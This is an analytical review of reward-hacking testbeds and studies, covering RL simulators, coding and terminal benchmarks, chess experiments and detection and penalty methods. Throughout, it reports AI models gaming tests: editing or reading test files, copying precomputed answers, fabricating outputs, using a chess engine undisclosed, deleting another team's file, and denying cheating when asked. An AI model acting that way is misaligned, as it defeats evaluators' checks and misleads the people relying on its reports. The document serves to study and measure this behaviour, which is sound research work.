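*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) gives an unusually clear account of how such a reward is chosen. The researchers compared how closely the daily totals of several candidate rewards tracked clinical measures, such as time spent in the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute a similar process to designers, but one that relies on imagining typical behaviour, whereas these researchers used recorded patient-days. The simplest candidate gave a point for every moment in range, so maximising it would be the same as maximising time in range.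 Although this reward measured the right thing, the researchers found it unsatisfactory in tests because it was hard to learn from. It gave too little information at high glucose levels, and the agent sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals.

### The pandemic simulator's original reward

The pandemic simulator has a similar history. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, built it to search for policies that protect hospitals at the lowest economic cost. Each day, an agent playing the government can raise, lower or keep the current stage of restrictions, from 0 to 4. Leaving aside a small penalty for changing the stage, the daily reward is

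−0.4 × max((critical patients − capacity) / capacity, 0) − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5.

In a simulated town of 1,000 people with a hospital capacity of 10, a day of the strictest restrictions carries a penalty of 0.1 points, the same as a day with an average of 2.5 patients above capacity. Kompella and colleagues call the mapping from restriction stages to economic cost arbitrary and write that real policymakers would replace it with actual costs.

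Kompella and colleagues' reward has no term for political cost. Pan and colleagues' proxy, which combines health with the severity of restrictions, also omits political cost, but their true reward includes it. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Kompella and colleagues would presumably have considered this a success. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules with few visible infections may provoke unrest.

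Omitting political cost matters because governments care about unrest. But anyone advising a government would almost certainly know that lockdowns can be unpopular. Kompella and colleagues even gave each simulated person a probability of breaking the rules. A designer who left out political cost would most likely have done so because it is hard to measure or seemed to be somebody else's job.

Pan and colleagues' proxies in the pandemic and glucose simulators are realistic because they closely resemble rewards that other researchers had already chosen in good faith. But Pan and colleagues added a different true reward, which weakens the claim that the proxies failed, because the original designers were not trying to achieve the new goal.

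### Tuning until the agent hacks

Laidlaw and colleagues describe their environments as realistic, except for the tomato world, which they include as an illustration. Their traffic and pandemic proxies follow Pan and colleagues. In the tomato world, they replaced the original bucket with a sprinkler that makes the plants look watered, although Leike and colleagues had given a working sprinkler as an example of an honest solution.

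They also needed a base policy for each task. For traffic, they imitated a model of human drivers; for glucose, a conventional controller; and for the pandemic, a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. For the tomatoes, they trained a policy on the true reward and made 10 percent of its moves random. The first three are behaviours a real designer might have in mind, but the fourth requires the true reward, which a real designer would not have in usable form.

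The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not attempted |

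Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, and in traffic the loss was about 25 times as large. These figures show that severe hacking is possible in each task, but not how often it would happen in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues write that they tuned the training settings mainly so that the agent would optimise the proxy properly and "reward hacking would occur without regularization". This was reasonable because they were testing whether keeping the agent close to the base policy prevents hacking, so they needed tasks where hacking would otherwise occur.

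Practitioners, however, tune rewards to remove failures. The driving researchers whom Knox and colleagues contacted, for example, had adjusted theirs until the behaviour looked right. If one of them had seen a car parked on the ramp, they would have changed the reward and trained again. The testbed keeps an early reward that a practitioner would usually try to fix, so it best represents failures that nobody notices during trial runs.

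### Which proxies a competent designer might choose

The rule for missed pathways has to be adjusted here because its third test depends on what the designer knew, and a testbed's designer knows about the flaw. The table therefore gives the verdict that would apply if an honest designer had chosen the proxy. "Known omission" means that such a designer would almost certainly have known what the proxy left out.

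| Proxy | Likely verdict | Could a competent designer have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes that look watered | Missed pathway | Yes, though not in so small a world |
| Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Average speed for commute time | Missed pathway | Yes, but probably with other terms |
| Speed only near the merge | Missed pathway or known omission | Yes, if wider monitoring cost too much |
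| Harm to health penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Political cost ignored | Known omission | Yes, and researchers have |
| Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | Yes |
| Penalty for shooting in Riverraid | No general failure, but a missed bug | No |
| Health risk in place of cost (Pan and colleagues) | Known omission | Yes, but not to minimise cost |
| Insulin cost prioritised over health (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Misweighting or known omission | Unlikely |

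Two of the eleven proxies clearly imitate a missed pathway, and a third might. In each case the agent raises the proxy without achieving the goal, by covering its eyes, blocking a ramp or moving congestion out of view. The documented failures that passed the rule had the same form. Of the three, the speed proxy best models real mistakes, because the measure is natural, the exploit is not obvious from the formula, and practitioners have used a similar measure.

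How realistic the four misweightings are depends on the size of the error. Any designer who combines several aims has to guess at weights, as Kompella and colleagues openly did, and CARLA's tiny collision penalty shows that real weights can be very far off. A testbed that shrinks a weight therefore reproduces a common mistake, even though it doesn't reproduce an overlooked route.

The two least plausible choices are the shooting penalty and the insulin cost. Riverraid already displays its score, and players earn points by shooting enemies, so a designer who wanted a high score would have no reason to penalize shooting. In the diabetes simulator, the agent can only give insulin, and the only purpose of giving it is to control glucose. A designer who rewarded the agent for saving insulin would know that this put glucose control at risk.

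## Proxies in language-model testbeds

Unlike the simulated control tasks, most language-model testbeds involve no training. Researchers give an already trained model a task, describe in words what they want, and record whether the model cheats. The results therefore show behaviour the model had before the test, whereas the CoastRunners agent learned its behaviour by training on the proxy. The testbeds differ mainly in what makes their proxies wrong, and some of these errors resemble practitioners' mistakes much more closely than others.

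### Learned reward models

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 testbed, the proxy is a small reward model that has imperfectly learned the preferences of the large one that stands for the truth. In the simplest version, a language model wrote n answers to a question and the researchers kept the one that the small model scored highest. As n grew, the gain in true score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

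Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The true score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls back to its starting level at d = α/β.

This design matches real practice well, except for the labels. The large model produces them, so they are correct by definition, whereas human raters can prefer the wrong answer. If raters like flattery, a proxy that learned their preferences perfectly would still reward it. The testbed cannot reproduce that failure, which probably contributed to the problems with the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

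Once a policy also hacks the large model, as happened when Laidlaw and colleagues copied the design, the testbed can't distinguish better answers from answers that both models overrate. The small model was trained on the large one's labels, so it probably shares some of its errors, and comparing their scores doesn't reveal those errors.

The closest form of missed pathway is an unseen common cause, as in Gao and colleagues' example of long answers. But anyone who trains a reward model knows it will contain errors of this general kind, even if they don't know which ones.

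### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released ImpossibleBench in 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* explains that the benchmark takes programming problems from two existing collections and changes the tests so that no correct solution can pass. An agent can pass only by fitting its program to the faulty tests or by editing them. The pass rate is therefore also the cheating rate, and nobody has to judge individual runs.

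*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that four models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks, on 100 samples each. These rates are hard to interpret as dishonesty, because a programmer whose written instructions contradicted the tests might reasonably conclude that the tests showed what the customer wanted.

A test that fails every correct program is a coding bug under the rule used here, because it distorts the score whatever the system does. Practitioners make this kind of mistake, as Mechanize's staff admitted. Labs could also keep such tasks in training by accident. If a lab discards tasks that its model never passes, as Barber and Denain's interviewees described, it will remove an impossible task when the model is honest but keep it when the model sometimes cheats.

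### Loopholes that researchers plant

Planted loopholes also make cheating easy to detect, but they leave the task possible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* puts them in 21 text games, including Wordle and Sudoku. Each game comes with a simulated file system that contains something the player should not use. In the 13 single-player games, this is a file with the solution. Five of those games also have a bug in the rules. In the eight two-player games, agents can read their opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

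Across 12 models, the average hack rate ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied by type of loophole. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs but edited what the opponent saw in only 5.7 percent. Rule bugs had the highest average rate, 34.8 percent, but the paper acknowledges that a model could trigger some of them by accident. For example, one bug in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle allows a large disk to sit on a smaller one, a mistake that a weak player might make anyway.

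*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to practical computing tasks. For each task, a script adds a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and the system records every attempt to read or change those files. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model accessed them.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
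| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

The general warning told agents that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that they should avoid it. The paper treats this as the most realistic condition, because a designer who doesn't know about a loophole can't name it. Gemini's increase under this warning may be due to chance, since it is 11 more runs out of fewer than 90.

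*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* says its system "observes only the hacks we plant". An agent that cheats in any other way counts as honest, so the paper calls its rates lower bounds. But they could also be too high, because opening a file is not always cheating. The paper says the folder's readme indicates that agents should not explore the folder, but the readme text it prints only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them. The system counts that run the same as one in which an agent secretly copies the solution.

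Planting a reference solution imitates a real mistake, since an honest author could forget to delete the folder containing it. A similar oversight let Qwen's coding agents find published answers, but they had to reconnect to a public project, while the agents in this testbed only had to open a labelled folder.

When researchers plant a loophole, the cheating rate they measure depends partly on how well they hid it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* offers six levels of loophole difficulty for the single-player games, from telling the agent where the solution is to encrypting the solution and storing the key elsewhere. Agents cheated less when the loophole was harder to reach.

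### Shortcuts beside an honest route

Other testbeds leave several shortcuts open but can still be solved honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses programming problems from LiveCodeBench, one of the two collections behind ImpossibleBench. Agents can cheat by writing the expected answers directly into their programs or by editing the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited files, and compared these methods with human review. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

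The four models that cheated on most of ImpossibleBench's tasks cheated on at most 2 percent of EvilGenie's, again with 100 samples each. Both testbeds allow agents to fit a program to the visible tests, and the most obvious difference is that an honest program can pass in EvilGenie but not in ImpossibleBench. The difference in cheating rates suggests that the models mostly use this shortcut when they have no honest way to succeed, although the testbeds differ in other ways.

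*Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses longer tasks, such as searching logs or building a small machine-learning system. In one task, an agent must find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight steps, but OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers nearby and copied them in two steps. In another task, a DeepSeek model noticed that the checker tested only whether results were plausible, and made up its results. A grader that the agent cannot access recomputes the answers, so the researchers can measure correctness and cheating independently.

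Exploit rates for 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had less reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

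The rates also depended on how hard the tasks were to solve honestly. In harder versions of the tasks, successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the exploits stayed the same. No model cheated less on the harder versions. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.2 percent and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. A flawed verifier may therefore look safe on easy tasks but be exploited by the same model on harder ones.

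*Reward Hacking Benchmark* defends its realism by stating that the standard environment copies common practice and contains no deliberately added exploits. This defense is only partly convincing, because the pipeline adds decoys to the tasks and someone had to place the precomputed answers where the agent could read them. The paper's main precedent is SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark that keeps test files in a workspace the agent can read.

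So the shortcuts imitate a common habit, even if nobody left these particular files in by mistake. The habit is also easy to correct. Measures such as stricter checks and restricted file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and barely changed task success (83.2 against 82.8 percent). The paper calls these measures "technically straightforward but rarely implemented". Skipping them counts as missing a pathway only if the designer never considered that an agent might read the grader's files.

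### Loopholes that task authors leave in

Native loopholes come closest to real misspecification because the people who wrote the verifiers were trying to get them right. *Terminal Wrench* collects such cases from five public benchmarks for command-line agents. Each task has an instruction, an environment and its own tests, much like the tasks that labs buy for training. The researchers began the project after noticing bypassable verifiers while reviewing one benchmark. They think growing demand for tasks pressures task writers to release them quickly, often without searching thoroughly for ways to cheat.

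The researchers ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, prompting agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. This produced 395 candidates, and further trials confirmed 331 of them, or 17.8 percent of the original tasks. The share ranged from 12.9 to 24.0 percent across the five benchmarks.

The dataset's 3,632 exploits are mostly simple. About 62 percent involve programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic, 29 percent involve made-up output, and only 12 percent involve replacing or altering system tools. Some exploits fall into more than one category. A verifier therefore typically fails by checking less than its author wanted.

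Most of these cases would pass the first two tests for a missed pathway. The recorded run shows the route, and reweighting the existing checks would not close it. The third test can't be settled because *Terminal Wrench* has no record of what the authors were thinking. An oversight is likely, since an author who realised that an empty program could pass would usually add another check. But that is an outsider's guess, so these cases remain undetermined.

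The way the researchers selected tasks also limits what the collection can show:

- **Agents were following instructions to cheat.** The counts show which verifiers an agent can bypass, not how often agents would do so unprompted. Even with these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42 percent of its second-stage runs, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **Only loopholes that the tested models found are included.** A stronger model might get past verifiers that survived.
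- **One benchmark dominates.** SETA supplies 241 of the 348 entries in a breakdown that counts some tasks twice, so its authors' habits have a large influence.
- **Only errors that let bad work pass appear.** A verifier that rejects good work is also misspecified, but a search for cheats won't find it.

The last point matters most for the hypothesis because a collection of bypassed verifiers will contain many unseen ways to raise the proxy and almost no misweightings. It is therefore no better than the published lists of failures for estimating how common missed pathways are.

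Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for flaws in benchmarks more systematically. They identified eight recurring patterns in past incidents, turned them into a checklist for designers, and built a system in which coding agents search benchmarks for flaws. If the same errors keep recurring, designers can check for many of them in advance. But a list drawn from past incidents may miss flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

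Other studies measure how often models exploit loopholes already present in their tasks, without being encouraged to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the standard prompt, models passed 41.5 percent of attempts on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 percent of attempts honestly. All but one model cheated at least once. Many searched the internet for published solutions. A stricter prompt reduced this, but some of the cheating shifted to probing the test system.

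*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

These rates depend on finding the cheating afterwards. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first looked for unusually high scores on one group of tasks. When it found cheating on a task, it read all of that model's runs on the task and discovered many more attempts, most of which had not shown up in the scores because they failed. On other tasks, scores could not exceed 1, so a successful cheat looked the same as an honest success. METR used another model to flag suspicious runs there, but both methods produced many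 false alarms. Researchers who study practitioners' own proxies therefore give up the automatic detection that planted loopholes allow.

### When the instructions are ambiguous

Language-model agents receive written instructions as well as a score, and either can differ from what the designer wants. Chess experiments show how much the wording can matter. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the game by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after learning that normal play would not work.

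Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a newer chess experiment by Dean Valentine with GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told Astra that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. It did not mention that a chess engine was available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed using it in its final answer.

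Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short definition that required the decisions to come from the model's own thinking but did not forbid tools. Astra read the definition at the start of all five new games, never used the engine and lost every time. Five games is a small sample, but the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If the new wording had made no difference, randomly dividing the 25 games into groups of 20 and 5 would put all five games without the engine in the smaller group only about once in 53,000 times.

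A much smaller change worked almost as well. When the prompt referred to "your own reasoning" and included no definition, Astra used the engine in one of ten games. Hoang had tried 41 variations to find short wordings that worked, but these ten games were new, so the search doesn't explain the low rate.

Hoang concludes that Astra may have considered the engine part of its ability, which is plausible for a model trained to use tools. Astra may instead have understood the purpose of the first test but exploited its vagueness, an excuse the definition removed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Astra didn't mention the engine, which is somewhat suspicious, but the prompt didn't ask it to describe its methods. A commenter, Brendan Long, objects that users can't try every wording to find one that works, so they need a model that does what they mean the first time.

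Whether this was a proxy failure depends on what the evaluator wanted to know. A win with the engine would have earned a point under every prompt. If the goal was to measure Astra's own chess ability, the score was a bad proxy because it measured the engine's strength. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly holds that an evaluation's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

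By that standard, the 20 games are reward hacking, but they are weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule. They are also not an example of a missed causal pathway. Hoang describes the original prompt as a honeypot, so the route through the engine was planted. If a tester had forgotten that an engine was installed, that would have been a missed pathway, and a clearer prompt would have hidden the mistake without correcting the score.

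The same ambiguity affects the text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Their prompts don't say whether agents may read other files, which the researchers left out on purpose because real instructions are often incomplete. The paper cites records in which models acknowledged the rules before cheating, and models that almost always cheated again after doing so once. These are better evidence of intent than a single opened file, though a model that believed the files were allowed would probably also open them repeatedly.

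### Cheating rates of current models

The December 2026 report that Cawley covered appears to be the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. Cawley's headline includes a warning about models that cheat on low-stakes tasks, and *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026) attributes a similar warning to Gray Swan. The company writes its own tests and keeps them private so models can't learn them in training.

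*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The table combines four rates from the tracker with four from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
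| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. If each model completed about 125 runs, a rate of 0.8 percent would come from a single run.

Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of cheating, which includes crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. If an honest designer had rewarded the amount of space freed without considering other teams' files, the deletion would be an unseen effect on the goal. Most of the other testbeds here instead offer a way to raise the score.

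The same models cheat at very different rates on different tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary results from another set of planted loopholes, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. In one environment, adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

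Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Cheating occurred in 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most testbeds run agents alone, so the cheating rates they measure may not apply to agents that share their work.

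peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that had native flaws in its grading, after raising the target score so that the model could not reach it easily. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws, despite having cheated in almost none of its runs in most of the planted environments. This is one task in a quick study, but it suggests that a model may learn to avoid recognisable planted loopholes while still exploiting the ones that task authors leave by mistake.

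## Whether realism matters for what testbeds show

If a model can avoid planted loopholes while exploiting accidental ones, as Fable 5.2 may have done, a low cheating rate in a testbed could be misleading. The general argument against artificial proxies goes like this:

1. People use testbed results to predict reward hacking in real systems or to choose remedies for it.
2. These results depend on what is wrong with the proxy.
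3. Proxies in testbeds go wrong in different ways from real proxies.
4. So the results may not carry over to real systems.

Each premise is true of some testbeds and some uses, but not of all.

Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the 1940s. Ecological validity is how closely a test's conditions resemble the conditions researchers want to draw conclusions about. Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term, used it more narrowly to mean how well a cue predicts some property of the world in ordinary surroundings. In his sense, the correlation r in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is the ecological validity of a proxy as a cue to the true reward.

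Brunswik also proposed "representative design", in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In one study, a researcher stopped a student at random moments in her daily life and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. A representative study of reward hacking would draw its proxies at random from those that practitioners use. Collections of native loopholes come closest, but they include only the proxies that somebody has exploited.

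### Experiments that need not resemble the world

*In Defense of External Invalidity*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Douglas Mook, replied that many good experiments are artificial and are no worse for it. One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which had a choice between a wire "mother" that supplied milk and a cloth one that didn't. The monkeys clung to the cloth mother, which counted against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. This situation doesn't occur in the wild, but the theory made a prediction about it, and the prediction was wrong. Mook concluded that an experiment doesn't need a realistic setting to test whether something can happen, or to test a theory about why it happens.

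This defence covers several uses of testbeds. Pan and colleagues showed that optimising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the two correlate positively, and one artificial example is enough to show this. An artificial example can also show that a safety method sometimes fails. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six toy environments with a monitor that misses some hacks. The researchers tuned these environments until a small language model reliably learned to hack and penalties failed to suppress the hacks the monitor missed. The environments therefore show that penalties can fail, but not how often they fail in practice.

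Mook's defence doesn't cover predictions of how often models will hack, rankings of models, or estimates of how much a remedy will help, though researchers use testbeds for all three. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for forecasting, before training starts, when a model will begin to hack detectably. The forecasts captured changes in timing when the researchers varied model size, learning rate, number of attempts or prompt order. These checks all varied the training procedure, so they are weak evidence that the forecasts would work for a reward with a different flaw.

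An artificial experiment can show that a mechanism exists, but not whether it operates in a real system. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, discusses this problem for "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Biologists can compare a model organism with the species it stands for, but nobody can yet examine the dangerous future models that these faulty ones represent. Golechha and colleagues suggest giving the model its fault in a way that could plausibly happen in practice. By that standard, the realism of the proxy matters even for research on mechanisms.

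### Whether results depend on the kind of error

Pan and colleagues' detection task provides the most direct comparison of proxy errors. A detector runs an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares that policy's action probabilities with those a trusted policy would give in the same situation. It measures how far apart they are using the Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger distance, then scores the policy by the average distance over the run or by the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

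The table gives each detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100 percent and random guessing gets 50.

| Task and error in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon (percent) | Range of Hellinger (percent) |
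|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Highway merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Highway merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 71.4 |
| Pandemic, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 88.1 |

The detector did well on misweighted proxies when it used the mean Jensen-Shannon distance, but no better than chance on ontological ones. Testing it only on misweighted proxies would have greatly overestimated its value. Using the range of Hellinger distances instead reversed much of this order and worked best on the pandemic proxy, where the mean had done worst, possibly because a policy that behaves very differently for a few steps can have a large range but a small average. These results suggest that no kind of error is hard for every detector, and that a detector's score on one kind is a poor predictor of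 its score on another.

Even this conclusion is tentative because the samples are small. The misweighted merge proxy has seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 81.0 percent means the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly. A detector that scored policies at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

The kind of error is also confounded with other differences. The pandemic and traffic policies come from different simulators. The three merge proxies share a simulator but have different trusted policies. The trusted policy for the misweighted proxy is a network with two layers of 96 units, while the one for the ontological proxy has a single layer of four. The detector may have done worse on the ontological proxy because such a small network is a poor standard of comparison.

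Studies of language models vary the error in other ways. In *BAITBENCH*, the same agents reward hacked in 82.5 percent of judgements on a family of tasks whose training and test data shared entities, but in 16.3 percent on a family whose data contained no signal to learn. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models are much worse at detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the code than hacks visible in its form.

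*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether detectors carry over between sycophancy, needlessly long answers and gaming of code tests. They carried over fairly well between sycophancy and long answers, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two faults was code gaming. Similarly, training against sycophancy alone cut answers from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 165 reached by training against all three faults. It cut code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, compared with 21.4 percent after training against all three.

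Simple instructions also work much better in some settings than in others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings. Telling models not to use the relevant exploit nearly eliminated false sales reports, but it did much less to stop them from writing programs to satisfy an incorrect test. In four pairs of open models, additional reasoning training raised the exploit rate by an average of 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

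There is good evidence that results depend on the setting, and that a remedy's effect in one testbed poorly predicts its effect in another. The evidence that results depend on the kind of proxy error is weaker, because these studies changed the task along with the error.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

One remedy should work regardless of why the proxy is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training on the proxy while penalising the policy for moving away from the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any r-correlated proxy. It guarantees that

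(J(π,R) − J(π₀,R)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π,R̃) − J(π₀,R̃)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

The left side is how much the new policy π improves on the base policy π₀ in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The first term in the square brackets is the improvement in the proxy, measured the same way. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. It equals the ratio of how often the new policy produces a state-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The theorem requires that the base policy sometimes produces every pair the new policy produces.

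If the improvement in the proxy exceeds the square-root term, the true reward must improve too. A higher correlation makes this easier, because √(1 − r²) shrinks as r approaches 1. The theorem suggests maximising

J(π,R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²).

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with the one developers commonly use for language models, which is based on KL divergence and compares only the two policies' choices of action. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 0 is the base policy's true reward and 100 is the true reward of a policy trained directly on it. The percentages are calculated from the median results in their paper.

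| Task | KL penalty on actions (percent) | χ² penalty on states and actions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70 | 84 |
| Pandemic | 1 | 11 |
| Glucose | −3 | 86 |
| Tomatoes | 18 | 124 |

The tomato result exceeds 100 because training on the true reward did not find the best possible policy. The gap between the penalties is also very large for glucose. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose rises far above the usual range. Unlike the common penalty, the χ² penalty accounts for that change in the patient's state.

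In Mook's terms, this is a fair artificial test. The theory predicts that comparing states as well as actions will help for any correlated proxy, and it helped in all four tasks. The percentages are less likely to hold in practice, because for each method the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a practitioner without access to the true reward could not identify. Calculating λ from the theorem doesn't solve this, because estimating r also requires some measurements of the true reward.

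Staying close to the base policy is most useful when the missed route lies outside ordinary behaviour. Suppose human drivers choose some action with probability q and the trained policy chooses it with probability p. If there is only one alternative, then

χ² = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)).

If humans block the on-ramp once in 1,000 opportunities, a policy that blocks it half the time has a χ² of about 249. Changing the balance between two common actions from 50:50 to 60:40 gives a χ² of 0.04. The penalty for the exploit is therefore very large, but the policy still has room to improve ordinary driving.

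The remedy helps much less when a common cause already distorts the proxy within ordinary behaviour. Suppose a language model knows a lot about half the questions it receives. It gives long answers to 90 percent of those questions and 10 percent of the rest. An answer is worth 1 point if the model knows the subject and 0 if it doesn't. Long answers lose 0.2 points because they take more of the reader's time. The proxy gives 1 point for a long answer and 0 for a short one.

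If training can change only the length of the answers, not what the model knows, every additional long answer lowers the true reward, even though length correlates with the true reward at about 0.71 here. If the share of long answers rises from 50 to 60 percent, the average true reward falls from 0.40 to 0.38, however similar the two policies are. With the penalty strength from the theorem, this change would raise the proxy reward by 0.10 but incur a penalty of at least 0.12, so the best policy would be to change nothing, which prevents harm but brings no improvement.

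Laidlaw and colleagues' results for language-model answers fit this account. Their best penalty prevented the drop in true score caused by training on the proxy alone, but it raised that score only 0.57 points above the base policy's. Without a policy trained on the true reward for comparison, it is unclear how much improvement was possible.

A route may also be part of ordinary behaviour because the base policy already uses it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of which reconstruct real regulations as they were before anyone closed their known loopholes. For example, the rules for airline tickets let travellers save money by booking a connecting flight and leaving the airport at the layover.

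A language model trained to earn a high score under these 32 sets of rules found 61.25 percent of the known loopholes without being asked to look for any. Without that training, the same model found 53.75 percent when the researchers sampled many answers. Many of the loopholes were therefore within its ordinary output, where a penalty for unusual behaviour has little effect. Liu and colleagues tested such a penalty on three of the regulations, and it barely changed how many loopholes the model found.

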